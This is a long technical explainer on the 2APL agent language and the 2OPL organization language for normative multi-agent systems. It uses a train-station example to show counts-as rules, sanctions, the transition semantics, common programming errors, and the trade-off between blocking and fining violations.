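# Programming normative multi-agent organizations with 2APL and 2OPL

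## Agents, organizations and the place of 2APL

2APL and 2OPL are programming languages for systems in which many independent programs act on one shared environment. Mehdi Dastani and his colleagues at Utrecht University developed both from about 2008, with partners in Luxembourg, Nottingham and elsewhere. 2APL ("A Practical Agent Programming Language") is for writing the participants, and 2OPL ("Organization Oriented Programming Language") is for writing the program that regulates them, called the organization. The organization holds the shared environment, checks each new state against a set of rules, and either blocks an action that would break a rule or imposes a penalty afterwards. Researchers in this field call the rules norms, and a system that contains them a normative multi-agent system.

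2APL and 2OPL often appear together in the literature, but they serve different purposes and each can be used without the other. An organization can regulate agents written in any programming language.

### What a 2APL agent contains

In this literature, a software agent is a program that runs on its own for some time, takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve its objectives. Examples include an automated bidder in an online auction and the controller of a simulated car. 2APL is one of the BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent languages, in which an agent forms plans (intentions) to reach its goals (desires) based on what it takes to be true (beliefs). These mental terms refer only to data structures. An agent's beliefs are a small database in Prolog, a logic programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules, and its goals are a list of situations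 to bring about.

Take a passenger in a station hall whose goal is to be on the train. In the syntax that Dastani (2008), in *2APL*, set out, the program could look like this:

```
Beliefs:
  at(hall).

BeliefUpdates:
  { not has(ticket) }  StoreTicket()  { has(ticket) }
  { at(X) }            Board()        { not at(X), at(train) }

Goals:
  at(train)

PG-rules:
  at(train) <- at(hall) |
    { getTicket(hall); @station(enter(),_);
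      @station(embark(),_); Board() }

PC-rules:
  getTicket(P) <- at(P) |
    { @station(buy_ticket(),_); StoreTicket() }
  event(delay(M),station) <- at(hall) |
    { send(friend,inform,late(M)) }

PR-rules:
  @station(buy_ticket(),_);X <- true |
    { @station(ask_clerk(),_);X }
```

The planning goal rule (PG-rule) applies first. Its head, `at(train)`, matches a goal and its condition, `at(hall)`, matches a belief, so the interpreter adds the plan between the braces to the agent's current plans. The first step of that plan, `getTicket(hall)`, is a procedure call, which the interpreter replaces with the body of a procedure call rule (PC-rule). Steps that begin with `@station` are external actions in an environment called "station". `StoreTicket()` and `Board()` only change the agent's own database.

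PC-rules also handle messages from other agents and events from the environment. The second PC-rule in the example makes the agent message a friend when news of a delay arrives. An event triggers its plan once and then disappears, but a goal stays in the list if a plan fails to achieve it, so the agent can try another plan.

If the ticket machine is broken, the environment returns a failure for `buy_ticket`, and the plan stops with the failed action still at its front. The plan repair rule (PR-rule) then replaces that action with a different one, with `X` standing for the rest of the plan. Once `Board()` adds `at(train)` to the agent's beliefs, the interpreter deletes the goal, because a 2APL agent does not pursue a state that it believes already holds.

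A separate file lists which agents to start, how many copies of each, and which environments each may access. Every environment is a Java object, and an external action calls one of its methods. An agent can decide to attempt `enter()`, but the Java code determines the result. The agent learns the result only if it checks the environment, receives an event from it, or gets a return value from the call. A programming mistake can therefore leave an agent believing it is on the train when it is still in the hall.

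This division between agent and environment leaves room for an organization to be added later. Dastani said in 2008 that keeping the multi-agent level separate from the individual level would allow designers to add constructs for social and organizational concepts. By then his group had used 2APL in courses, for auctions and negotiation protocols, and to control the iCat robot, but he thought a real evaluation would require other people to use it on harder problems.

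### Why the rules go outside the agents

The passenger above buys a ticket because its programmer put `getTicket(hall)` in the plan. Without that call, the agent would still reach the train, but without paying. A designer who wrote every agent in the station could read the code and restore the call. In an open system, where agents from many owners come and go, the designer has no such access. The code may be secret or in a language the designer has never used, and the owner may change it at any time.

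*Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, 2008) presents the first of the Utrecht organization languages. It describes agents as autonomous, meaning that each pursues its own objectives, and heterogeneous, meaning that outsiders may not know how an agent works inside. The formal model therefore records only that agent *i* performed external action α and moved from one internal state to another, without specifying either state. It does not assume that agents can reason about the norms or even know that there are any.

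The model still makes three substantial assumptions. The system's programmer must be able to start each agent's executable program, and the organization must be able to observe every external action. The organization's own code must also determine how each action changes the shared environment. This third assumption gives the organization power over agents it cannot inspect. A passenger may try to enter the platform, for example, but is on it only once the organization updates the environment accordingly. The first two assumptions can be hard to meet, since a public web service does not launch its clients' programs and staff at a real station do not see everyone who enters.

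Other researchers had already regulated agents from outside. Some coordinated them with low-level devices such as process synchronization. Others, whose work was closer to Utrecht's, borrowed from institutions. The ISLANDER/AMELI platform ran "electronic institutions" in which agents could not violate norms, while the S-Moise+ middleware allowed violations but had no built-in response to them. Dastani and colleagues wanted a language that could block some violations and punish others, and that gave each program an exact mathematical meaning.

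### Norms inside the agent and norms outside it

There are two ways to impose a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour on a smart road. The manufacturer can write the limit into the car's software so that the controller never selects a higher speed. This is a built-in norm, which is part of the agent's own program and shapes its choices. Or the road authority can use a camera to read the number plate of any car that passes too fast and send the owner a fine. This is an external norm, which is part of the environment and applies to what the car does, regardless of why.

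The built-in limit appeals to the road authority because a car that obeys it never speeds and nobody has to watch. But the authority then depends on every manufacturer to install the limit correctly and update it when it changes, and cannot easily tell whether they have. The camera needs no cooperation from manufacturers and treats all cars alike, including those driven by humans. When the limit changes, the authority has to update it in only one place.

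The camera's weaknesses follow from the same arrangement. It catches only the speeding it can detect, it acts after the fact, and a driver in enough of a hurry may decide the fine is worth paying. An external norm can also leave drivers no choice, as a barrier that stays closed does. The two kinds of norm can be combined in one car if its software takes the camera and the likely fine into account when choosing a speed. N-2APL, a later extension of 2APL, is a language for programming norm-aware agents of this sort.

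### Where "counts as" comes from

A camera can measure a speed of 120 kilometres an hour, but it takes a rule to classify that speed as an offence. The Utrecht languages write such rules in a form that comes from philosophy.

In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle distinguished two kinds of rules. Regulative rules govern behaviour that would exist without them, as table manners govern eating. Constitutive rules create what they govern, as the rules of chess create checkmate, and have the form "X counts as Y in context C". They connect brute facts, which hold regardless of any institution, to institutional facts, which depend on one. For example, they make a piece of paper with certain ink on it count as a five-dollar bill. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle argued that constitutive rules and institutional facts rest on collective acceptance, so paper is money because people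 continue to treat it as money.

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot brought the phrase "counts as" into formal logic in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). They studied who can bring about an institutional fact. For example, a couple becomes married when an authorized official pronounces them married, but not when a guest says the same words. Jones and Sergot wrote "A counts as B in institution *s*" as a special conditional, A ⇒ₛ B. This conditional implies that *s* operates under the constraint "if A, then B", which need not hold outside *s*.

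Davide Grossi, one of the designers of the 2008 language, had worked out a plainer reading of "X counts as Y in a context" in his Utrecht doctoral thesis, *Designing Invisible Handcuffs* (2007), and in papers with John-Jules Meyer and Frank Dignum. The basic version treats the statement as a classification, meaning that every situation in that context that is an X is also a Y. Classification behaves like an ordinary if-then statement. If being on a train without a ticket is a violation, so is being on a train without a ticket on a Tuesday, and if violations are grounds for a fine, being on a train without a ticket is too.

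Dastani and colleagues write each norm as a simple rule that derives institutional facts, such as "a violation has occurred", from facts about the environment. This makes the norms easy to run on a computer. After each external action, the interpreter applies the rules until they yield nothing new. The resulting institutional facts are the organization's assessment of the current state.

The translation loses some of Searle's theory. The context C no longer appears in the rule, because the whole program serves as the context. Collective acceptance is also gone, since a rule derives a violation whether or not any agent accepts the rule or has heard of it. That would be a serious omission in a theory of society, but it is close to what the designers needed for regulating agents whose internal workings are unknown, because an agent that rejects the institution is still judged by its rules.

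### The line of work from 2008 to 2013

In the first version of the language, the interpreter recomputed the institutional facts after every action and kept none of the old ones. The organization therefore no longer registered a violation once the state that caused it had passed, unless a fine or some other trace remained in the environment. Dastani and colleagues published the paper on this version in the proceedings of a 2008 Dagstuhl seminar, and in 2009 Springer published a revised version from a workshop held in Sydney in September 2008. Much of the later work extended what a norm could refer to. On the agents' side, the main step was *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (2012), in which Alechina, Dastani and Logan turned to agents that deliberate about obligations, prohibitions and sanctions.

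| Year | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2APL | A language for single agents with beliefs, goals, plans and three kinds of rule |
| 2008 | First counts-as language | An organization that judges states by counts-as rules, then blocks or punishes |
| 2009 | Version with history and roles | Norms that can refer to past events and to the role an agent plays |
| 2009 | Version with deadlines | Conditional obligations and prohibitions that hold until a deadline |
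| 2010 | Norm change | Rules for altering the norms while the system runs |
| 2012 | N-2APL | Agents that weigh norms and sanctions against their own goals |
| About 2013 | Distributed version | Several organizations that share the work of one and exchange facts |

The name 2OPL belongs to the organization side of this table. 2APL and N-2APL are for agents.

In *On the Semantics*, Astefanoaei, Dastani and colleagues prototyped a related normative language in Maude, a system for executing formal specifications. Maude comes with a model checker, which searches a program's possible runs for breaches of a stated requirement.

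### The software and its condition

More software is available for running the agent programs than the organization programs. SourceForge, a host for open-source projects, registered 2APL on 22 September 2009, and its *A Practical Agent Programming Language* (2009) lists the licence as version 3 of the GNU General Public License. Dastani (2010), in *2APL*, announced a new open-source release on 25 October 2010, with an editor for the Eclipse programming environment. Softpedia's *Apps filed under* (2013) lists the "2APL Platform Beta" with the date 28 April 2013, which may be the date of the listing rather than of the software.

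The 2APL source code is now on Bitbucket, under the account "goldenagents". According to Utrecht University's *How to Get 2APL Source Code*, the platform no longer works on Java 9 or later, because it loads each environment in a way that newer versions of Java forbid. The suggested fix is to install Java 8, released in 2014.

Development moved to libraries for ordinary Java. Utrecht University describes two versions of 2APL, a Java library and the original language with its own execution platform. According to the university's *Net2APL*, the library began when the group recast 2APL as an object-oriented design called OO2APL, and Net2APL continues that work for agents spread over several machines.

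Another descendant, Sim-2APL, runs agents in lockstep for simulations. Each agent senses, reasons and proposes its actions once per clock tick, and the environment carries out the actions after the tick, so a run can be repeated exactly. Version 2.0.0 came out on 1 December 2021, and *Sim-2APL* (2021) lists among its uses a study of how norms affected the number of COVID-19 cases. A developer's copy on GitHub was last changed on 20 May 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *A 2APL Java library for step-based simulations* (2019).

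2OPL has no comparable record. The project has been on SourceForge since 21 June 2010. SourceForge's *2OPL* (2010) describes an interpreter that is built on Prolog and supports three ways of specifying norms, but gives no date for the latest change. Softpedia's *2OPL Interpreter* lists the program as an 881-kilobyte "alpha", an early test release. Programmers who use it should expect to work with a research prototype and learn some Prolog.

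## Writing the basic program: facts, effects, violations and sanctions

The passenger in the 2APL example calls three external actions, `buy_ticket`, `enter` and `embark`, but the organization determines what they do. Dastani and colleagues used such a station as the worked example for their 2008 language. Their program is short enough to give whole. The comments after the `%` signs are additions, and the effects stand in the order in which a paying passenger needs them:

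```
Agents:
  passenger PassProg 1                   % one copy of this agent

Facts:
  { -at_platform, -in_train, -ticket }   % starts outside, has not paid

Effects:
  { -ticket }                 buy_ticket  { ticket }                  % uses the machine
  { -at_platform }            enter       { at_platform }             % walks in
  { at_platform, -in_train }  embark      { -at_platform, in_train }  % gets on

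Counts-as rules:
  { at_platform, -ticket }  =>  { viol1 }   % an offence, but possible
  { in_train, -ticket }     =>  { viol⊥ }   % forbidden outright

Sanction rules:
  { viol1 }  =>  { fined10 }                % the penalty
```

The minus sign means "not". A passenger should buy a ticket before going onto the platform or the train, but to avoid queues nobody checks passengers one by one at the entrance. Instead, a passenger who reaches the platform without a ticket pays a fine. Boarding the train without a ticket is impossible, because the program marks it with `viol⊥`, which is reserved for states that must never occur.

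The later 2OPL interpreter has the same building blocks. SourceForge lists them as brute facts, effects of actions, norms and sanction rules.

### The five parts of the program

Each entry under `Agents` has a name, a reference to an executable program and, optionally, the number of copies to start. Unlike a 2APL start-up file, the list does not specify which environments each agent may use. In *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009) deliberately omitted this from their version of the language because they wanted norms and sanctions to determine which agents can access which environments.

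`Facts` gives the starting state of the environment as a set of literals. A literal is a proposition, such as `ticket`, or its negation, `-ticket`. The language has separate vocabularies for brute and institutional facts, and only brute facts may appear here.

The programmer has to list what is false as well as what is true, because the condition `-ticket` holds only if the set of facts contains `-ticket`. Leaving this literal out of the starting facts therefore disables every norm in the station. The passenger could not buy a ticket, since `buy_ticket` requires `-ticket`, but could walk onto the platform and the train unpunished, since both counts-as rules also require it. The prototype that Aştefănoaei and colleagues built in Maude avoids this problem by treating any missing fact as false.

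The facts also do not include the passenger they apply to. If the programmer changed the number of passengers from 1 to 2, one purchase would count for both because they would share a single `ticket` fact. The 2009 version adds variables, so the platform rule becomes `at_platform(X), not ticket(X) => viol_ticket(X)` and the fine becomes `fined(X,25)`. A program for more than one passenger needs this form, but the version without variables is easier to trace by hand.

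Each line under `Effects` has the form `{precondition} action {postcondition}`, where the postcondition lists only the facts that change. For example, `embark` requires a passenger who is on the platform and not in the train, and it reverses those two facts while leaving `ticket` unchanged. An action may have several lines. For example, buying a ticket could have one line where a working machine gives a ticket and another where a broken machine loses the passenger's coin. Dastani and colleagues require these lines to have mutually exclusive preconditions, so that at most one applies in any state. If none applies, the action cannot take place.

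It is easy to leave something out of a precondition. The published `enter` requires only `-at_platform`, which is also true of a passenger in the train, so a passenger who has boarded can perform `enter` again and end up with both `at_platform` and `in_train`. Changing the precondition to `{ -at_platform, -in_train }` prevents this.

The 2008 grammar has no construct for telling an agent how its action turned out. Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer ran into this problem in *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, using a closely related language they called ORWELL. They added a special `return` fact to carry a result back to the agent. In their test program, agents around a table share chopsticks, and each needs two to eat. The first version returned nothing when an agent reached for a stick that another agent was holding. Some agents then assumed they had the stick and went on to pick up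 their other one, breaking their intended protocol. Dennis and colleagues fixed this by defining an effect for failed attempts too.

A rule under `Counts-as rules` has a condition, which may mix brute and institutional literals, and a consequence, which may contain only institutional ones. The condition can therefore include an earlier violation. In an example from Aştefănoaei and colleagues, a driver who speeds commits a violation, and if the driver then fails to pay the fine in time, the two together count as a further violation.

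Only `viol⊥` has a fixed meaning. The programmer chooses the name `viol1`, and the violation would have no consequences without a sanction rule that mentions it. The 2009 version puts the rules for `viol⊥` under a separate heading, "Regimentation rules", and allows only brute facts in their conditions.

`Sanction rules` work in the opposite direction, from institutional facts to brute facts. The sanction is applied automatically, with no police agent to issue it, and Dastani and colleagues compare this to automatic traffic control. The fact `fined10` stands for a fine of ten euros, but the language does no arithmetic with it, so another program has to read the fact and collect the money. A sanction can also be a reward. For example, Dennis and colleagues give new food to an agent that has finished eating and put both sticks down.

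### One step of execution

The state of the whole system has three components, written ⟨A, σb, σn⟩: the internal states of the agents, the brute facts and the institutional facts. A single rule determines how an external action changes this state:

```
Ai ∈ A      Ai --α(i)--> Ai′      σb ⊨ Φ      σb′ = up(α(i), σb)

σn′ = Cl_Rc(σb′) \ σb′            σn′ ⊭ viol⊥

S = Cl_Rs(σn′) \ σn′              σb′ ∪ S ⊭ ⊥
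------------------------------------------------------------------
⟨A, σb, σn⟩  -->  ⟨A′, σb′ ∪ S, σn′⟩
```

The step below the line can happen only if everything above the line is true.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ai, Ai′ | Internal state of agent *i* before and after the action |
| A, A′ | States of all agents, with Ai replaced by Ai′ in A′ |
| α(i) | External action α by agent *i* |
| Φ, Φ′ | Precondition and postcondition of that action |
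| σb, σb′ | Brute facts before the action and after its effect |
| σn, σn′ | Institutional facts before and after the action |
| Rc, Rs | The counts-as rules and the sanction rules |
| Cl_R(X) | The closure: X together with everything the rules R derive from it |
| S | The sanctions that this step adds |
| ⊨, ⊭ | "Entails" and "does not entail" |
| ⊥ | A contradiction, such as `ticket` together with `-ticket` |
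| ∪, \ | Union of two sets, and removal of one set from another |

The organization begins by checking that the current brute facts satisfy the precondition of the action (σb ⊨ Φ). It then computes what the environment would look like afterwards, using the update function:

```
up(α(i), σb) = (σb ∪ Φ′) \ ( {p | -p ∈ Φ′} ∪ {-p | p ∈ Φ′} )
```

The function adds the postcondition and deletes whatever contradicts it. For example, when a passenger with a ticket performs `embark` from the platform, adding the postcondition gives `at_platform`, `-at_platform`, `in_train`, `-in_train` and `ticket`. The function then deletes `at_platform` and `-in_train`, leaving `-at_platform`, `in_train` and `ticket`.

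Next, the organization judges this new state by applying the counts-as rules in rounds. In each round it adds the consequences of every rule whose condition holds, and it stops when a round adds nothing new:

```
Cl_0(X)    = X ∪ consequences of the rules whose conditions hold in X
Cl_n+1(X)  = Cl_n(X) ∪ consequences of the rules whose conditions hold in Cl_n(X)
```

In the station program, at most one round derives new facts. But suppose the designer adds the rule `{ viol1, rush_hour } => { viol2 }`, and a passenger without a ticket enters the platform during rush hour. The first round derives `viol1`, the second derives `viol2` from it, and the third adds nothing. Removing the brute facts from the result leaves the new institutional facts, σn′.

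If σn′ contains `viol⊥`, the step does not exist and the organization refuses the action. Otherwise, the organization applies the sanction rules to σn′ and adds the resulting set S to the environment. One round is enough because the rules' conditions contain only institutional facts and their results contain only brute facts. The last requirement above the line is that the environment contains no contradiction after S is added.

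None of this uses the old institutional facts, σn, so the 2008 language keeps no record of a violation once its cause has gone. The judgement also covers the entire shared environment, including parts the acting agent did not change. Several of the errors below come from these two features.

Under the formal rule, a refused action changes nothing, and the agent never reaches its next internal state. A running interpreter needs a more definite procedure, and *Norms for Distributed Organizations* (Testerink 2012), a Utrecht master's thesis, describes the one 2OPL uses. The interpreter performs the action and checks the norms, and if it derives `viol⊥` it undoes both the effects of the norms and the action, which then counts as failed. Other systems try the action on a copy of the environment and change the real one only if the result is acceptable. Treating a refused action as failed matters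 for a 2APL agent because the failure can trigger one of its plan repair rules, and the agent could respond by going to buy a ticket.

### Three journeys through the station

The table shows the state after each action, including any sanction, for three passengers who all start outside the platform without a ticket.

| Journey | Action | Brute facts afterwards | Institutional facts |
|---|---|---|---|
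| Pays at once | `buy_ticket` | `-at_platform, -in_train, ticket` | none |
| | `enter` | `at_platform, -in_train, ticket` | none |
| | `embark` | `-at_platform, in_train, ticket` | none |
| Never pays | `enter` | `at_platform, -in_train, -ticket, fined10` | `viol1` |
| | `embark` (refused) | `at_platform, -in_train, -ticket, fined10` | `viol1` |
| Pays late | `enter` | `at_platform, -in_train, -ticket, fined10` | `viol1` |
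| | `buy_ticket` | `at_platform, -in_train, ticket, fined10` | none |
| | `embark` | `-at_platform, in_train, ticket, fined10` | none |

A passenger who never pays satisfies the precondition of `embark`, so the action's effect alone would put the passenger on the train. The organization computes the resulting state, derives `viol⊥` from `in_train` and `-ticket`, and blocks the action. Aştefănoaei and colleagues ran this case in their prototype, with a passenger whose plan contained only `enter` and `embark`. With the train rule switched on, the system deadlocked, meaning that no further step was possible.

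The passenger can pay late because `buy_ticket` has no condition about location, so the machine works from the platform too. The purchase removes the violation, since `viol1` no longer follows from the facts. The fine remains as the only trace of the offence, because only an effect could remove `fined10` and no effect in the program does.

### Contradictions and endless derivations

Dastani and colleagues warn about contradictory counts-as rules, and Aştefănoaei and colleagues warn about rules that never stop deriving facts and sanctions that create unjudged violations. The other errors described below were deduced by hand from the published definitions, using the station program, and are not findings of either group. An interpreter that departs from the definitions may behave differently.

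Suppose the station decides that children travel free, and the programmer adds an exemption next to the existing rule:

```
{ at_platform, -ticket }  =>  { viol1 }
{ at_platform, child }    =>  { -viol1 }
```

Suppose a child without a ticket tries to enter the platform. Both conditions hold, so the organization derives `viol1` and `-viol1`. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, including `viol⊥`, so the organization refuses the action. The rule meant to let children in free therefore keeps them out. No rule in the program explicitly blocks entry to the platform, so the programmer could spend a long time looking for the cause.

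Dastani and colleagues point out this behaviour and require that rules with contradictory consequences also have contradictory conditions. The exemption for children violates this requirement because a person can be a child and have no ticket. Changing the existing rule to `{ at_platform, -ticket, -child } => { viol1 }` and recording either `child` or `-child` for each passenger fixes this.

The condition is sufficient because the institutional facts can become contradictory only if two rules with opposite consequences both apply to a set of facts that is still consistent, and the condition rules that out. The paper's example, the rules `p => q` and `q => -p` over institutional facts, passes the test on its own, and it does no harm until another rule derives `p`. That rule then fails the test together with `q => -p`. A simple program could therefore catch all such errors by comparing every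 pair of rules before the system starts. A parser that checks only the grammar would accept the faulty rules.

Without variables, the closure always ends, because each rule can add its consequences only once. Aştefănoaei and colleagues show that with variables it may run forever. For example, a programmer who wants to say that committing a violation is itself a violation might write `viol(X) => viol(viol(X))`. This rule applies to its own output and produces a longer term in each round. They suggest either forbidding nested terms or requiring every counts-as rule to mention at least one brute fact in its condition and use the same variables on both sides.

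### Fines that do not add up

Suppose the program has one more effect, `{ at_platform } leave { -at_platform }`, so that a passenger can leave the platform and commit the same offence again. A passenger without a ticket performs `enter`, `leave` and `enter`. Each entry is a violation and leads to the sanction `fined10`. But the environment is a set, so adding `fined10` a second time changes nothing, and after ten entries without a ticket the passenger still owes only ten euros. Variables do not help, since `fined(anna,25)` is also a single element however often the rule produces it.

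The opposite error appears when the fine has a real effect outside the program, such as charging the passenger's credit card, an example Dastani and colleagues mention. Suppose the interpreter charges the card whenever the sanction rule applies, and an evader stands idle on the platform while forty other passengers each buy a ticket. After every purchase, the organization judges the whole environment again and finds the evader still on the platform without a ticket. The evader is charged 41 times, including the initial charge, and pays 410 euros for one offence. This repetition is not visible in the published semantics, because adding `fined10` again has no visible effect.

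Charging whenever the rule applies takes too much, and charging when `fined10` appears in the environment takes too little. The system should charge once for each continuous violation. The old institutional facts are still part of the system's state when the new ones arrive, so the interpreter can charge the card when `viol1` is in σn′ but not in σn. The evader then pays once on entering and nothing while standing still. Leaving removes `viol1`, so entering again without a ticket costs another ten euros.

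The obvious effect for paying the fine, `{ fined10 } pay { -fined10 }`, prevents a passenger who has paid once from ever being fined again. Under the update function, it removes `fined10` and leaves `-fined10` in the environment. If the passenger pays outside the station and then enters again without a ticket, the organization derives `viol1` and then the sanction `fined10`, which contradicts `-fined10`. The last requirement of the transition rule fails, and the organization refuses the entry. After paying, the passenger can therefore enter the platform only with a ticket.

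A careful programmer can cause the same thing from the start by listing `-fined10` among the initial facts, which the treatment of negation seems to encourage. Entering without a ticket would then be impossible, so no one would ever pay a fine. Sanctions that take something away have the same problem. A rule such as `{ viol1 } => { -permit }`, meant to withdraw a travel permit, would contradict the `permit` of anyone who had one and so block the offence it should punish.

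The repair is to let sanctions overwrite facts in the way effects do:

```
new brute facts = (σb′ ∪ S) \ ( {p | -p ∈ S} ∪ {-p | p ∈ S} )
```

An agent can then pay a fine and be fined again, and a sanction can withdraw a permit. Dennis and colleagues already use sanctions of this sort. In their program, the sanction rule `{viol(A)} => {-food(A), punished(A)}` removes the food from the plate of a diner who breaks the protocol.

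### A fine that locks the station

The organization checks the environment for violations before it applies sanctions, and does not check again afterwards. A sanction can therefore produce a state that counts as a violation under the rules.

Aştefănoaei and colleagues describe a driver who runs a red light. The system withdraws the fine from the driver's bank account, which pushes the account past its debt limit, and the bank's rules treat that as a violation with its own fee. Under the transition rule, the organization does not register this second violation in the step that causes it. They fix this by alternating between counts-as rules and sanction rules until neither adds anything. This process may never end, so they also restrict what sanction rules can produce.

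A more damaging case arises when the rule that the sanction triggers leads to `viol⊥`. Suppose the station wants to keep passengers with unpaid fines off the platform, and the programmer adds:

```
{ at_platform, fined10 }  =>  { viol⊥ }
```

A passenger without a ticket enters. When the organization evaluates this action, there is no fine yet, so it derives only `viol1`, accepts the action and adds `fined10`. The passenger is now on the platform with an unpaid fine, which the new rule forbids. The recorded institutional facts do not contain `viol⊥` because the organization computed them before it added the fine.

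The passenger now has no action left. The organization blocks buying a ticket because the resulting state would still contain `at_platform` and `fined10`. The rule about trains blocks embarking because the passenger still has no ticket. The passenger cannot perform `enter` because they are already on the platform.

The fine also blocks every other agent. Suppose a clerk agent tries to open a ticket window. The organization checks the entire environment that would result, finds the fined passenger on the platform, derives `viol⊥` and rejects the action. If the program has the `leave` action, the passenger can end the deadlock by leaving, but until then no other agent can act.

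The alternating repair of Aştefănoaei and colleagues does not prevent this, because it still checks for forbidden states only before the sanctions. One solution is to add a requirement to the transition rule:

```
Cl_Rc(σb′ ∪ S) ⊭ viol⊥
```

This repeats the test on the environment with the sanctions included. Entering without a ticket would then fail at once, because the fine would make it forbidden for the passenger to be on the platform. The station keeps running, but passengers can no longer commit the offence and be fined for it, which the designer may not have wanted.

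The other solution leaves the transition rule alone and changes the program. The fine itself no longer closes the platform. Instead, a clerk agent has an action that marks the fine as overdue, and only overdue fines keep a passenger out:

```
Agents:
  clerk ClerkProg 1

Effects:
  { fined10 }  call_in  { overdue }

Counts-as rules:
  { at_platform, overdue }  =>  { viol⊥ }
```

These lines replace the rule about `fined10` on the platform. A passenger who enters without a ticket receives the fine, but can still buy a ticket and board. Once the passenger has left, the clerk performs `call_in`, and the passenger's next attempt to enter the platform fails. If the clerk performs `call_in` while the passenger is still on the platform, the organization rejects it and the other agents continue. Unlike `fined10`, which is added as a sanction without a check, `overdue` is added by an action that the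 organization checks before accepting.

A programmer can look for this danger without running the program. The programmer lists the facts that sanction rules can add, then examines every rule for `viol⊥` whose condition depends on one of them, directly or through other counts-as rules.

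## Choosing between blocking an action and punishing it

The station program fines passengers who reach the platform without a ticket, but keeps them off the train altogether. The language does not dictate that division. In the introduction to their 2008 paper, Dastani and colleagues describe a station where boarding without a ticket brings a higher fine. A few pages later, their program blocks the same act with `viol⊥`. Changing the program back to a fine takes two lines:

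```
Counts-as rules:
  { in_train, -ticket }  =>  { viol2 }      % was viol⊥
Sanction rules:
  { viol2 }  =>  { fined25 }
```

Researchers call blocking "regimentation" and punishing after the fact "enforcement". The designer can choose between them separately for each rule, and the choice depends on what the organization can control, what it can monitor and what the agents care about.

### What blocking requires

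Blocking a violation prevents the harm it would cause, and nobody has to detect it, judge it or collect a fine. Blocking also works equally well on agents that have no money or don't know the rule. *A Normative Organisation Programming Language for Organisation Management Infrastructures* (Hübner, Boissier and Bordini, 2010) recommends blocking for norms whose violation would put the organization at serious risk.

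To block an action, the organization must know its effect before that effect becomes final and be able to refuse it. The 2008 language meets both conditions by assumption, because its own effect rules determine what every external action does. The system from Hübner and Boissier's group undoes forbidden operations much as 2OPL does, by restoring a saved copy of the earlier state. This works only if operations run one at a time and the program can reverse their effects. For example, a program can delete the record of a new group member, but it cannot recall an email that someone has already read.

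*A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations* (Boissier and Hübner, 2009) states that blocking an action requires the infrastructure to have strict control over it. The system it presents mostly blocks actions that exist only inside the organization, such as taking a role in a group that is already full.

Many rules cannot be enforced by blocking the forbidden action. In *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues point out that a smart road can close a lane but cannot realistically block speeding on a motorway, where speed bumps are not an option. The driver or the car's software controls the accelerator, so the road authority can only respond to the speed it measures.

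Blocking also makes the designer's mistakes more harmful. The faulty exemption for children in the previous section kept every child without a ticket off the platform, and those children could do nothing about it. If the mistake had led to a fine instead, they could have travelled and claimed the money back.

### What punishing requires

Dastani and colleagues prefer enforcement (punishing a violation) to regimentation (blocking it) where possible, because regimentation sharply reduces the agents' autonomy. Under enforcement, a passenger who finds the ticket machine broken can still walk onto the platform and accept the fine. The designer does not have to foresee the broken machine, because the passenger can decide whether the trip is worth the penalty. Enforcement can also be cheaper to run, which is why the station leaves its platform open.

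Enforcement depends on detecting violations, so the station can fine only the passengers it observes without a ticket. Detection is still needed when the norm is built into the agents if they can choose to break it. Dybalova and colleagues note that it is unclear how such a system could deal with violations without an outside component to detect them and impose sanctions.

The sanction must also affect the agent or the environment. A fine has no effect on a program that has no budget and whose owner never sees the bill. A sanction that repairs the damage works even if it doesn't change the agent's behavior. Dastani and colleagues say the response is meant to return the system to an acceptable state, which a fine alone may not do.

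### How large a fine has to be

Consider a simpler station where passengers can ride without a ticket and the only penalty is a fine. All the numbers here are illustrative. A ticket costs 3, the fine is *F*, and inspectors check a share *p* of all trips. A passenger who only wants to minimize cost buys a ticket when the expected fine exceeds the price:

```
p × F  >  3
```

| Fine | Trips checked | Expected fine | Cheaper choice |
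|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all | 10 | buy a ticket |
| 10 | one in four | 2.50 | ride without one |
| 10 | one in three | 3.33 | buy a ticket |
| 50 | one in four | 12.50 | buy a ticket |

With one check in four, the fine has to exceed 12 before buying a ticket becomes cheaper. The station could instead keep the fine at 10 and check more than 30 percent of trips. Raising the fine needs no extra inspectors, but it may not deter every passenger. Someone with only 10 in the bank cannot lose 50, so their expected loss at one check in four is still 2.50. Someone who thinks that inspectors check one trip in twenty also expects a fine of 50 to cost 2.50, and rides without a ticket even if the true rate is one in four.

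The calculation also assumes that every detected offence costs the full fine, so the station needs the correction from the previous section, which charges once for each continuous violation.

A fine that deters most passengers still leaves some violations. Suppose that queueing for a ticket would make a passenger miss a train, at a loss of 20. Buying a ticket then costs 23 in total, while riding without one costs 12.50 on average with a fine of 50. This passenger boards without paying, and the fine would have to exceed 92 to prevent it. A designer who wants to leave room for emergencies may accept this, but one who wants nobody on the train without a ticket needs `viol⊥`.

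The 2008 language has no construct for chance, since the organization judges every state. An additional agent can supply it:

```
Agents:
  inspector InspProg 1

Effects:
  { -inspected }  inspect  { inspected }
  { inspected }   move_on  { -inspected }

Counts-as rules:
  { in_train, -ticket, inspected }  =>  { viol1 }
```

This rule replaces both the platform rule and the `viol⊥` rule for the train, and the starting facts must include `-inspected`. The system now records a violation by a passenger without a ticket only while the inspector is checking the train. `InspProg` determines how often the inspector checks, so the station can change the rate of checks without changing the norm.

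*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework by Fagundes and colleagues in which self-interested agents compare the expected utility of obeying and violating a norm, given the severity of the sanction and the probability of detection. Agents written in N-2APL instead rank goals and sanctions by priority, so a sanction's place in that ranking matters more than its expected size.

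### How other systems divide the work

According to Dastani and colleagues, the ISLANDER/AMELI platform for electronic institutions relied on blocking alone. Hübner and colleagues more cautiously list blocking as a main mechanism of AMELI.

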